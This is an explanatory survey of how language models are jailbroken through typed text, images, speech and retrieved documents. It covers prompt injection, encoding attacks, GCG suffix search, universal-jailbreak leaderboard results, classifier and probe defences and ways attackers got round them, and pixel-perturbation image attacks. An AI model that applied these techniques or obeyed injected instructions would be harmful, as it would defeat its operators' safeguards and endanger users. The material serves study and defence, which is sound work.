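# Text, multimodal and retrieval-augmented inputs as attack surfaces for jailbreaking language models

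## How text, images, speech and retrieved documents reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Firms build chat assistants, search tools and office software on such models, and developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce output that this training was meant to prevent or that the rules of the company operating the assistant forbid. Users of ChatGPT began to share jailbreaks on social media soon after its release in late 2022, mostly as text to paste into the chat window. Many models now also accept photographs and speech, and many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. Each of these is an *attack surface*, a route by which an attacker's content can reach the model and change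 what it does. A defence that works on typed text may do nothing against a photograph of the same words or a sentence in a retrieved document. The difference depends largely on how each kind of input reaches the model and what form it has when it arrives.

### One question by three routes

Suppose an employee wants to know how much she may spend on a hotel in Lyon, and asks her company's assistant.

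She can type the question. Software called a tokeniser cuts her sentence into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers (a vector) that is close to the vectors of tokens with similar meanings. Her sentence is only a small part of what the model receives. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout. The *system prompt* comes first. It contains the operator's instructions for how the model should behave, and the chat window does not show it. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow in order, separated by a special delimiter token. The model takes all of this as one sequence, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds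 it to the end and repeats the process until it produces a delimiter. Commercial providers generally stop users from writing into the model's side of the conversation. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can write anywhere in the sequence, including the opening words of the model's reply.

She can also photograph a printed booking form with her question scribbled in the margin. A separate network called an *encoder* then replaces the tokeniser. In a common design, it divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each, and another small network converts those vectors into the format of token embeddings. The converted vectors join the vectors for any text she typed in a single sequence. A model that takes pictures this way is a *vision-language model*. The words in the margin never pass through the tokeniser, so a filter that scans typed text for forbidden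 requests cannot check them. Speech can be handled in the same way, with an encoder that turns short slices of the recording into vectors. Other products first run a speech recogniser and pass on only the transcript, which a text filter can check, and the model never receives the tone of voice or background noise. Two assistants that accept speech may therefore have quite different attack surfaces.

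By either route, the model can answer only from what it learned in training, and its training data probably didn't include the company's travel policy. The third route, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), supplies the missing text by fetching passages from a document collection, the *corpus*, and adding them to the model's input. The system first ingests documents from sources such as a shared drive, a wiki and mailboxes, splits them into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a component called the *retriever* picks the most relevant passages, and the system concatenates them with the question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, built such a system on English Wikipedia. They split the articles into 20,464,398 paragraphs and had the retriever return the top five for each question. Their retriever used BM25, a long-established formula that scores a passage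 by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Other retrievers compare embeddings, so they can match a question about "hotels" to a passage about "accommodation".

An and colleagues write the whole process as

*r* = *G*(*i* ⊕ *D*ₖ ⊕ *q*)

where *q* is the user's query and *D*ₖ = {*d*₁, …, *d*ₖ} is the set of *k* documents that the retriever judges most relevant to it (*k* was five in their system). The symbol *i* stands for the instruction, for instance to answer the question from the documents alone. The sign ⊕ stands for the template that joins the pieces into one structured input, *G* is the language model and *r* its response. Without retrieval the formula shrinks to *r* = *G*(*i*′ ⊕ *q*), with a different instruction *i*′. Two features of the longer version matter for security. Everyone who can put a document into the corpus has a chance to write part of the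 model's input. And *G* takes a single argument: the operator's instruction, the employee's question and five passages by unknown hands all go in through the same opening.

### Why labels do not make a boundary

Developers surround each piece of the input with tags that give its role (system, user, assistant, or "tool" for material fetched from outside). They also train the model to rank system text above user text and to treat tool text as information, not as orders. These measures do not separate instructions from data as strictly as the parameterised queries that programmers use to prevent SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries send the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command, whatever it contains.

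The developer Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes it as SQL injection with prompts, because both arise from combining trusted instructions with untrusted input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance but thinks the comparison is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database handles commands and data by different mechanisms, which a programmer can keep apart, whereas a language model processes both by predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. A tag marking some of the text as data only adds evidence for that prediction, and nothing forces the model to obey it. His example is a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling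 the system to approve the candidate.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the style of a passage can outweigh its role tag in a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier (a *probe*) to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case, the probe gave the same passages a 2% probability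 of being user text.

The gardening conversation is only one example, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and linked it to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can use tools) leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where it measured the most. Training still gives models some resistance. In a separate test by the same team, standard injections hidden in a web page succeeded in 0–2% of cases on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Ye and colleagues think models resist mostly because they recognise familiar attacks, which would explain why new ones succeed. David C also accepts that marking external content makes injection harder, but he advises engineers to put their main effort into fixed limits outside the model on what the system can do.

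### Jailbreak and prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text or other content that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or operator's. It is *indirect* when someone other than the user places it in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but Willison (2024) distinguishes them. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks only applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input.

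Other sources distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection differently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. In a survey of attacks on agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate where an attack enters (the user's prompt, retrieved content, memory, a tool's output) from what it aims at, and count an injection as a jailbreak only if it bypasses an explicit safety policy. Their separation is more useful here because an attack can involve both an injection, which is a way of taking control, and a jailbreak, which is a result.

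If the employee coaxes the travel assistant into explaining how to forge a receipt, that is a jailbreak without injection, because the request is her own. If the assistant follows hidden instructions on a hotel's web page to recommend that hotel, that is an injection without a jailbreak, because recommending hotels is part of its job. The two overlap when hidden text on the page makes the assistant write something its safety rules forbid, or when the employee disguises her message as the system prompt to claim the operator's authority.

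### Form and author

These cases differ in who wrote the hostile content. That is independent of the content's form, which distinguishes the three routes. The form of an input (text, image, audio or video) is its *modality*.

| Form of the input | Written by the user | Written by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A forbidden request typed into the chat | An instruction inside an email, web page or policy document |
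| Image | A photograph of a written request | A scanned page or diagram with an instruction in it |
| Speech | A spoken request | A voicemail or meeting recording that the assistant summarises |

The table has no row for retrieval because retrieval is a route to the model, not a modality. A retriever may return a paragraph, a scanned invoice or a slide with a chart. If the system passes such a page to a vision-language model as an image, it exposes the image encoder to whoever made the page. Filters on retrieved text or user-uploaded images would miss an attack in that image.

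Who wrote an input changes the problem more than the input's form does. A user who meets a refusal can rephrase and try again within seconds, whereas the writer of a planted document may never learn whether the assistant read it. The operator can close a user's account but can't do this to an outsider who has none. When a third party attacks, the user is the likely victim, as in EchoLeak, a prompt injection sent by email to a commercial assistant. A third party's instruction may also be objectionable only because of its source. An employee could reasonably ask the assistant to "send the summary to this address", so training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it no grounds to refuse that instruction when an attacker writes it.

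### Safety training and two reasons it fails

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, *pretraining*, gives the model its knowledge and exposes it to any toxic content in that text. The developer then trains the model on sample dialogues, and after that on human preferences. People compare or score answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Peláez-González and colleagues list the usual criteria as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. *Safety training* is the part of these later stages that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and it uses far less data than pretraining.

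In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why the result is fragile, and most later writing on the subject uses their terms.

Wei and colleagues called the first *competing objectives*. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. If the user asks for a reply that begins with a cheerful agreement, the instruction looks harmless and the model follows it. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation. They tested this on 32 harmful requests taken from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of them, but to only 6% when the prescribed opening was a bare greeting. Forbidding the model to use the normal vocabulary of refusal got harmful answers to 25%, and reversing those rules got none. These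 controls show that the attacks depended on their particular wording, not merely on the presence of an extra instruction.

The second, *mismatched generalisation*, occurs when a model learns a skill in pretraining that safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' clearest example is Base64, a way of encoding any data as plain characters, which GPT-4 had evidently learned in pretraining. GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests when they were asked plainly, and 34% when both the request and the answer were in Base64. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the same period, answered none of the plain requests and 38% of the encoded ones. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, but 91% of its outputs were too muddled to classify, so it was safer only because it could not read Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger will not solve the problem, because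 safety training has to cover each new skill. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter needs to decode Base64 to flag harmful text encoded in it.

They offered all this as a hypothesis. Their evidence is indirect because they had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and developers have long since replaced the models they tested. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for areas that safety training covered with too few examples, where a small change to the prompt can make the model comply. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents tests of compound attacks as support for mismatched generalisation, arguing that safety training may not cover a combination even when it covers each part. Neither cause fully explains the hotel's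 hidden advertisement, where the request is harmless but the text containing it has no authority to instruct the model.

### What a new modality adds

Peláez-González and colleagues observe that the coverage of safety training depends on the modality of the input. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of multimodal jailbreaking, applies both of Wei and colleagues' causes to models that take images. Adding a modality should worsen mismatched generalisation in particular. To teach a model to understand pictures, a developer needs captioned pictures, which are abundant on the web. To teach it to refuse harmful requests made with pictures, someone has to compose those requests, such as a forbidden question in a photograph of handwriting, a diagram, or an innocent sentence whose "this" refers to something dangerous in the image. Each request needs a fitting refusal, as well as harmless counterparts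 so that the model does not learn to refuse photographs in general. Because this takes more work than collecting captioned pictures, a model's ability to understand images is likely to develop faster than its ability to refuse harmful requests that use them.

If the encoder represents a photographed sentence in much the same way as a typed one, a refusal learned on text should carry over without further training. The Base64 result is a reason not to rely on this, since GPT-4 understood the encoded requests well enough to answer them but did not refuse them as it had in plain English. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to settle the question, so it has to be tested by giving one model the same request in two forms.

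The argument also applies to retrieval, where the modality may not change. An and colleagues found that adding even harmless documents made most of the models they tested answer harmful questions more often. They suspect that an instruction to summarise sources is unlike the situations in which the models learned to refuse.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report such experiments as an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. The ASR can differ greatly depending on which is counted. For example, if an attack works on one attempt in five, trying each of 100 harmful requests once gives an ASR of about 20%. If the attacker tries each request five times and a request counts as a success when any attempt works, the result depends on whether the attempts are independent. If they are, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵,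 or about 0.33, so the ASR rises to about 67% with the same model and attack. If the attack always works on the same 20 requests and never on the other 80, the ASR stays at 20%. Real systems tend to fall somewhere between.

Wei and colleagues found that the best single attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests, and the best on Claude v1.3, a different attack, succeeded on 84%. When they counted a request as successfully jailbroken if any one of 28 attacks worked, both figures rose to 100%. This is a fair way to count for a user who can keep trying, but it would overstate the danger from an attacker who plants a document and has only one chance.

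Even a carefully counted ASR depends on more than the attack. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, treat each figure as the joint result of the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests, and the judge, which is often another model that labels responses as safe or unsafe. They found that the judge's verdict on identical outputs could change with the description of the forbidden behaviour it was given. They also warn that a low ASR may mean only that the model failed to carry out the disguised request. Wei and colleagues had encountered this problem with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests written in ROT13, but another 62% of its outputs were too unclear to count either way. A later model that reads the cipher fluently could have a much higher ASR with the same safety training.

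## Text prompts: from optimised suffixes to the 2026 search for universal jailbreaks

Until 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to generate them automatically had met with little success. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a *suffix*, a string of about 20 tokens that need not make sense to a human reader. The models it defeated are now old, so GCG matters here mainly as history. It showed that automated search could find jailbreaks, and that one suffix could work on many requests and on several models.

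### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG exploits competing objectives, as Wei and colleagues' prescribed openings did. The algorithm ignores the rest of the answer and tries only to make an agreeable opening probable. If *x* is the whole input, suffix included, and *y* = *y*₁ … *y*ₕ is the desired opening, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*) = −∑ᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

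This quantity, the loss, falls as the opening becomes more likely. The opening has to restate the request as well as agree to it. If the target were only agreement, the search might settle on a suffix that changes the subject to something the model would readily agree to, such as telling a joke.

The search is difficult because tokens are discrete. An attacker can't change a token slightly and see whether the loss falls, as they could with the brightness of a pixel in an image. GCG represents the token at each position as a vector with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. It computes the gradient of the loss as though those entries could take any value. The gradient estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.

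The estimate is a linear approximation to a highly nonlinear function, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the shortlist held 256 candidates for each of 20 positions, or 5,120 possible swaps. The algorithm picked 512 at random, ran the model on each to get the true loss, and kept the one with the lowest loss. It repeated this process for 500 steps. AutoPrompt, an older method, worked similarly but chose one position first and considered swaps only there. To find a suffix that worked on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each one only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

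On Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, the resulting suffix worked on 88% of those 25 requests and on 84% of 100 others not used in the search. AutoPrompt succeeded on 35% of the same 100. Both methods reached 98% on Vicuna-7B, an easier target.

GCG is a *white-box* attack because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. Commercial models' weights are secret, so Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on the commercial ones, which is called a *transfer* attack. With one such suffix, GPT-4 complied with 29.1% of 388 requests, up from 8.0% without a suffix, and GPT-3.5 complied with 47.4%. Counting a request as successful if any of four suffixes worked raised the figures to 46.9% for GPT-4 and 86.6% for GPT-3.5, but Claude 2 complied with only 2.1% even by that count. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna,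 on which they had optimised the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer was also unreliable. A longer search could make suffixes work better on the open models but worse on the commercial ones, and An and colleagues later found that GCG suffixes did not transfer to systems that add retrieved documents.

The standard for a successful attack in this period could be low. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) say they followed the same procedure in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They checked the output for a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counted the attack as successful if none appeared, so even nonsense could count as a jailbreak.

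### FAR.AI's test of four frontier models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard with a much stricter standard for jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They call a jailbreak *universal* if it gets usable help with at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

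Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these carry the harmful request, for example inside a story, a role-play or a document with gaps to fill. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, encode or otherwise transform the text, or send a fixed follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced *red-teamer*, someone who attacks a system to find its faults, put together another 500 for them.

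Timm and colleagues excluded GCG and all other *dynamic* methods, which adjust the attack to the target's responses or internals, because repeating such a search for every combination and request would be impractical. Even running every fixed attack on all 360 requests was impractical, so they tested the attacks in stages. In each domain, an attack was first tried on eight requests and had to succeed on at least four. Attacks that passed were tried on 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least 12. Those that passed again were tried on the domain's full set of 72 and had to succeed on at least 54.

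Three automated judges scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of the expected harmful content it contained, and an answer had to pass all three. Timm and colleagues checked the judges against 600 human-labelled answers. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed that share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 75% of requests would score about 57% and drop out of the counts below, so those counts are probably too low.

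| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The two methods' success rates were strongly correlated across the ten combinations of the two models and five domains (rank correlation 0.93), so expertise did not uncover a different kind of weakness. The red-teamer mostly used a few effective components and left out the useless ones.

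Both of the weaker models had plainly had safety training. When Timm and colleagues put each request to them ten times without any disguise, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one of the 360 and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Both models also labelled practically all of the requests harmful when asked only to classify them. They still helped when the requests came in another form, which fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation. A newer version is not always more resistant to jailbreaks. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better, and sometimes worse, in the other four domains.

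The dollar figures are easy to misread. The $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and ten near-copies of a single trick are harder to hit on by chance than ten unrelated tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, roughly

cost of the first jailbreak ≈ price per query × attacks tried before one works × queries per attack

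with a correction for near-copies. This came to between $102 and $206 per domain for Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak against any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), has Grok 4.5 giving way in every domain, which the technical report does not bear out. All these estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are a better guide to the ranking than to what a criminal would pay.

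### What "none found" establishes

After 1,000 random attacks with no success, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks drawn this way are universal jailbreaks. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues used it to derive their lower bound of about $14,200. The expert-guided attacks add to the evidence, since more than three quarters of them worked on Grok 4.5 and none worked on the two stronger models. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack. In the security company F5's index, Fable 5 likewise entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*AI Insights August 2026*), though a vendor's index is weak corroboration.

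Three in 1,000 is still a loose bound, because with more than 100 million combinations, some 300,000 could work. It also covers only fixed attacks in a chat, since Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to refusals or models acting as agents with tools. They did not count jailbreaks that work on only a few requests.

A narrow jailbreak can still have large consequences. F5 (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department imposed controls in response to a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow and non-universal, and that Fable 5 was unavailable until the department lifted them 18 days later, on June 30. The model returned with a new classifier for prompts that seek software vulnerabilities or exploit code, which Anthropic admits also flags some legitimate work. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its clean result presumably applies to the model with the new classifier.

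The ranking also dates from July 2026, before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI claims that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and an external testing programme that it ran.

### The layers around the model

Timm and colleagues credit the two strong results to *defence in depth*, the use of several safeguards that back one another up. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been improving theirs for more than a year. This explanation is a judgement that they did not test, since an outside attacker cannot switch off a commercial model's safeguards one at a time.

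One clue, however, is how often in their tests a provider's system blocked an undisguised request before the model had generated anything, which suggests a separate input filter. Anthropic's system did this for every request to Fable 5. Google's blocked at least 97% of the biology requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and almost nothing else. SpaceXAI's blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and very few in the other domains. Biology, which Google and SpaceXAI both filter heavily, is also the one domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak against either company's model.

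An input filter cannot be the whole explanation. Grok 4.5 was easy to break in chemistry even though its filter caught 39% of the plain requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked hardly any chemistry requests at the input stage, yet no universal jailbreak worked on it in that domain. Something later in the process must have stopped the jailbreaks, perhaps the model's own refusals or a check on its output.

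Anthropic has published experiments that do test the layers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two *guardrails* to a model, separate filters that were also language models, trained to recognise harmful content. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it and could stop it at any token. The *constitution* was a plain-English list of what to allow and what to forbid. It allowed high-school chemistry, for example, but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for each item, and the team produced more by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak. The classifiers were therefore trained on many disguises that ordinary safety training may not cover.

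Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No participant got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The most successful submissions mostly reworded questions to sound harmless or elicited very long answers, which gained marks from the automated grader because of their length.

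But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. For a second version, aimed at chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and used smaller classifiers. This version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for safety training alone. Unlike the prototype, it was not tested by a large group of paid attackers, so its result is weaker evidence.

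To compare the layers, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts. A model without harmlessness training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training lowered this only to 14%, but adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is probably so low because the participants had already changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filters.

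A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described two kinds of attack that got round this design. One splits a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. The other has the model answer in disguised terms that make sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier does not receive. The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the question. Attackers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design, compared with two in 226,000 on the new one. A vulnerability was serious if it got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the normal detail. The new system cost 50% more to run.

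Cunningham and colleagues made up for this with a monitor on the model's internal activations. It is a linear probe, like the one that Ye and colleagues used to study roles, and computes

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* and *b* are weights learned from examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute *a* in any case, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

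A probe also tends to make different mistakes from a text classifier, so the two together caught more attacks than two text classifiers did. Timm and colleagues think such probes can be harder to bypass than text filters because they draw on the model's own understanding of what it is writing. In Anthropic's final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a text classifier. For those, the final decision uses a weighted sum of both scores.

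In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. One vulnerability here and two in the earlier test are too few to show which system is safer. The absence of a universal jailbreak also calls for caution, because attackers in the same programme had found none in an intermediate version, and experts outside the programme then found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

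### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak is less dangerous if the disguise that gets it past the safeguards also makes the answer worse. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers they obtained were correct. Cunningham and colleagues had found that Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues examined whether stronger models lose as much accuracy when jailbroken, a loss called the "jailbreak tax".

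Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from people who had attacked the company's safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers. The researchers tested each jailbreak on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning, and compared each model's scores with and without the jailbreak. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

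Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. Much of the difference arose because the larger models could decode some ciphers that Haiku could not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with Base64 had protected it in the same way, and this protection disappears as models improve. Models lost more on tasks that need reasoning than on recall, with an average loss across all models of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a benchmark that mostly tests knowledge. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, even a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so long projects may be harder to carry out through a jailbreak than results on single questions suggest.

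Anthropic's current classifiers stop most of the 28, so the average is a weaker guide to present danger than the result for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack they did not stop. It is a dynamic method, meaning an automated search that learns from the defended system's responses. In Zhu and colleagues' test, it got between 92% and 100% of harmful biology prompts past the deployed classifier on three Claude models, and it lowered Opus 4.6's benchmark score by about 2%. Fable 5 was not among the three, so this does not contradict the leaderboard, but it shows that the leaderboard's clean results may owe a lot to the exclusion of dynamic attacks. Such a search takes more skill and money than trying combinations from a forum, but one run gave Zhu and colleagues 135 usable prefixes.

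They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful to an attacker. Their evidence comes from one company's models, and they assume that what holds for harmless biology questions also holds for harmful ones. Building a working weapon also takes much more than a correct answer to a test question. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker needs help with each of a project's many steps. If every step has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For a jailbreak that just reaches FAR.AI's 75% threshold, it is about 6%, and at 98% it is over 80%. Real attackers would do better at the lower rates because they can ask again, or take a refused question to another model that costs a few hundred dollars to break.

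## Images altered pixel by pixel

GCG's search is laborious because tokens are discrete, but pixels can be adjusted gradually. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and slightly raising one of them still leaves a valid photograph. By adjusting many of these numbers together, an attacker can make an image that leads a vision-language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The image may look like static or like an ordinary photograph with a faint grain. In 2023 two research teams used this method to jailbreak every open model they attacked. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether such images also work on models whose weights the attacker does not have.

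### Why pixels are easier to optimise than tokens

The image encoder, the language model and the small network that converts the encoder's vectors for the language model form one chain of calculations. An attacker with the weights can therefore compute how the loss depends on every pixel value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a single gradient calculation indicates whether to raise or lower each one, whereas GCG needed hundreds of trial runs to choose one token swap.

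Images also offer far more possibilities than text. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, using MiniGPT-4, an open model in which an image takes up as much of the input as 32 tokens. Each of the image's 150,528 pixel values has 256 settings, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images, or about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷. Thirty-two words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow only 10¹²⁸ combinations, and by the same calculation a 20-token suffix allows 10⁸⁰. The larger number of possibilities helps an attacker who can follow a gradient, because a huge number of the possible images are likely to work, but it would not help one who guesses at random.

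The attacker starts from an image *x* and looks for a *perturbation* δ, a set of small changes to its pixel values. Adapted from the general form in a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, the problem is to

minimise −∑ᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x* + δ, *q*ᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where *q*ᵢ is a request and *y*ᵢ the harmful text that the attacker wants in reply. The sum is the same kind of loss that GCG minimises. The expression ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value, and ε is the limit on it. If ε is 16/255, no value may move by more than 16 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness. That still leaves most values 33 settings, or up to about 10 to the power 228,000 images. Other versions of the bound limit the overall size of the change or the number of values that change.

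Each step of the usual method, *projected gradient descent*, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves any value that has passed the limit back to it.

Who sends the image determines whether the attacker must limit the changes to its pixels. A user jailbreaking a chatbot can upload pure static, but a third party who wants an employee's assistant to open a picture without arousing suspicion needs one that looks ordinary.

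### Two attacks from 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks on open models. They tried to make a model produce specific short toxic phrases in the middle of a harmless conversation. Two existing text optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, could alter up to 30 tokens. The better one succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some.

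The image attack started from random static and ran for at most 500 steps. It succeeded every time on all the models tested, which were LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. LLaVA required changes only about a third as large as the next most vulnerable model did, although the designs are similar. The standard for success was low, since a reply counted if it contained the toxic phrase anywhere, even if the next sentence retracted it.

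Carlini and colleagues optimised images for particular phrases, whereas Qi and colleagues wanted one image that would work with many requests. They found one by optimising an image to make only 66 derogatory sentences more likely, without including any requests. They showed MiniGPT-4 the image together with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful.

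| Input shown with the instruction | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| The panda altered within ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
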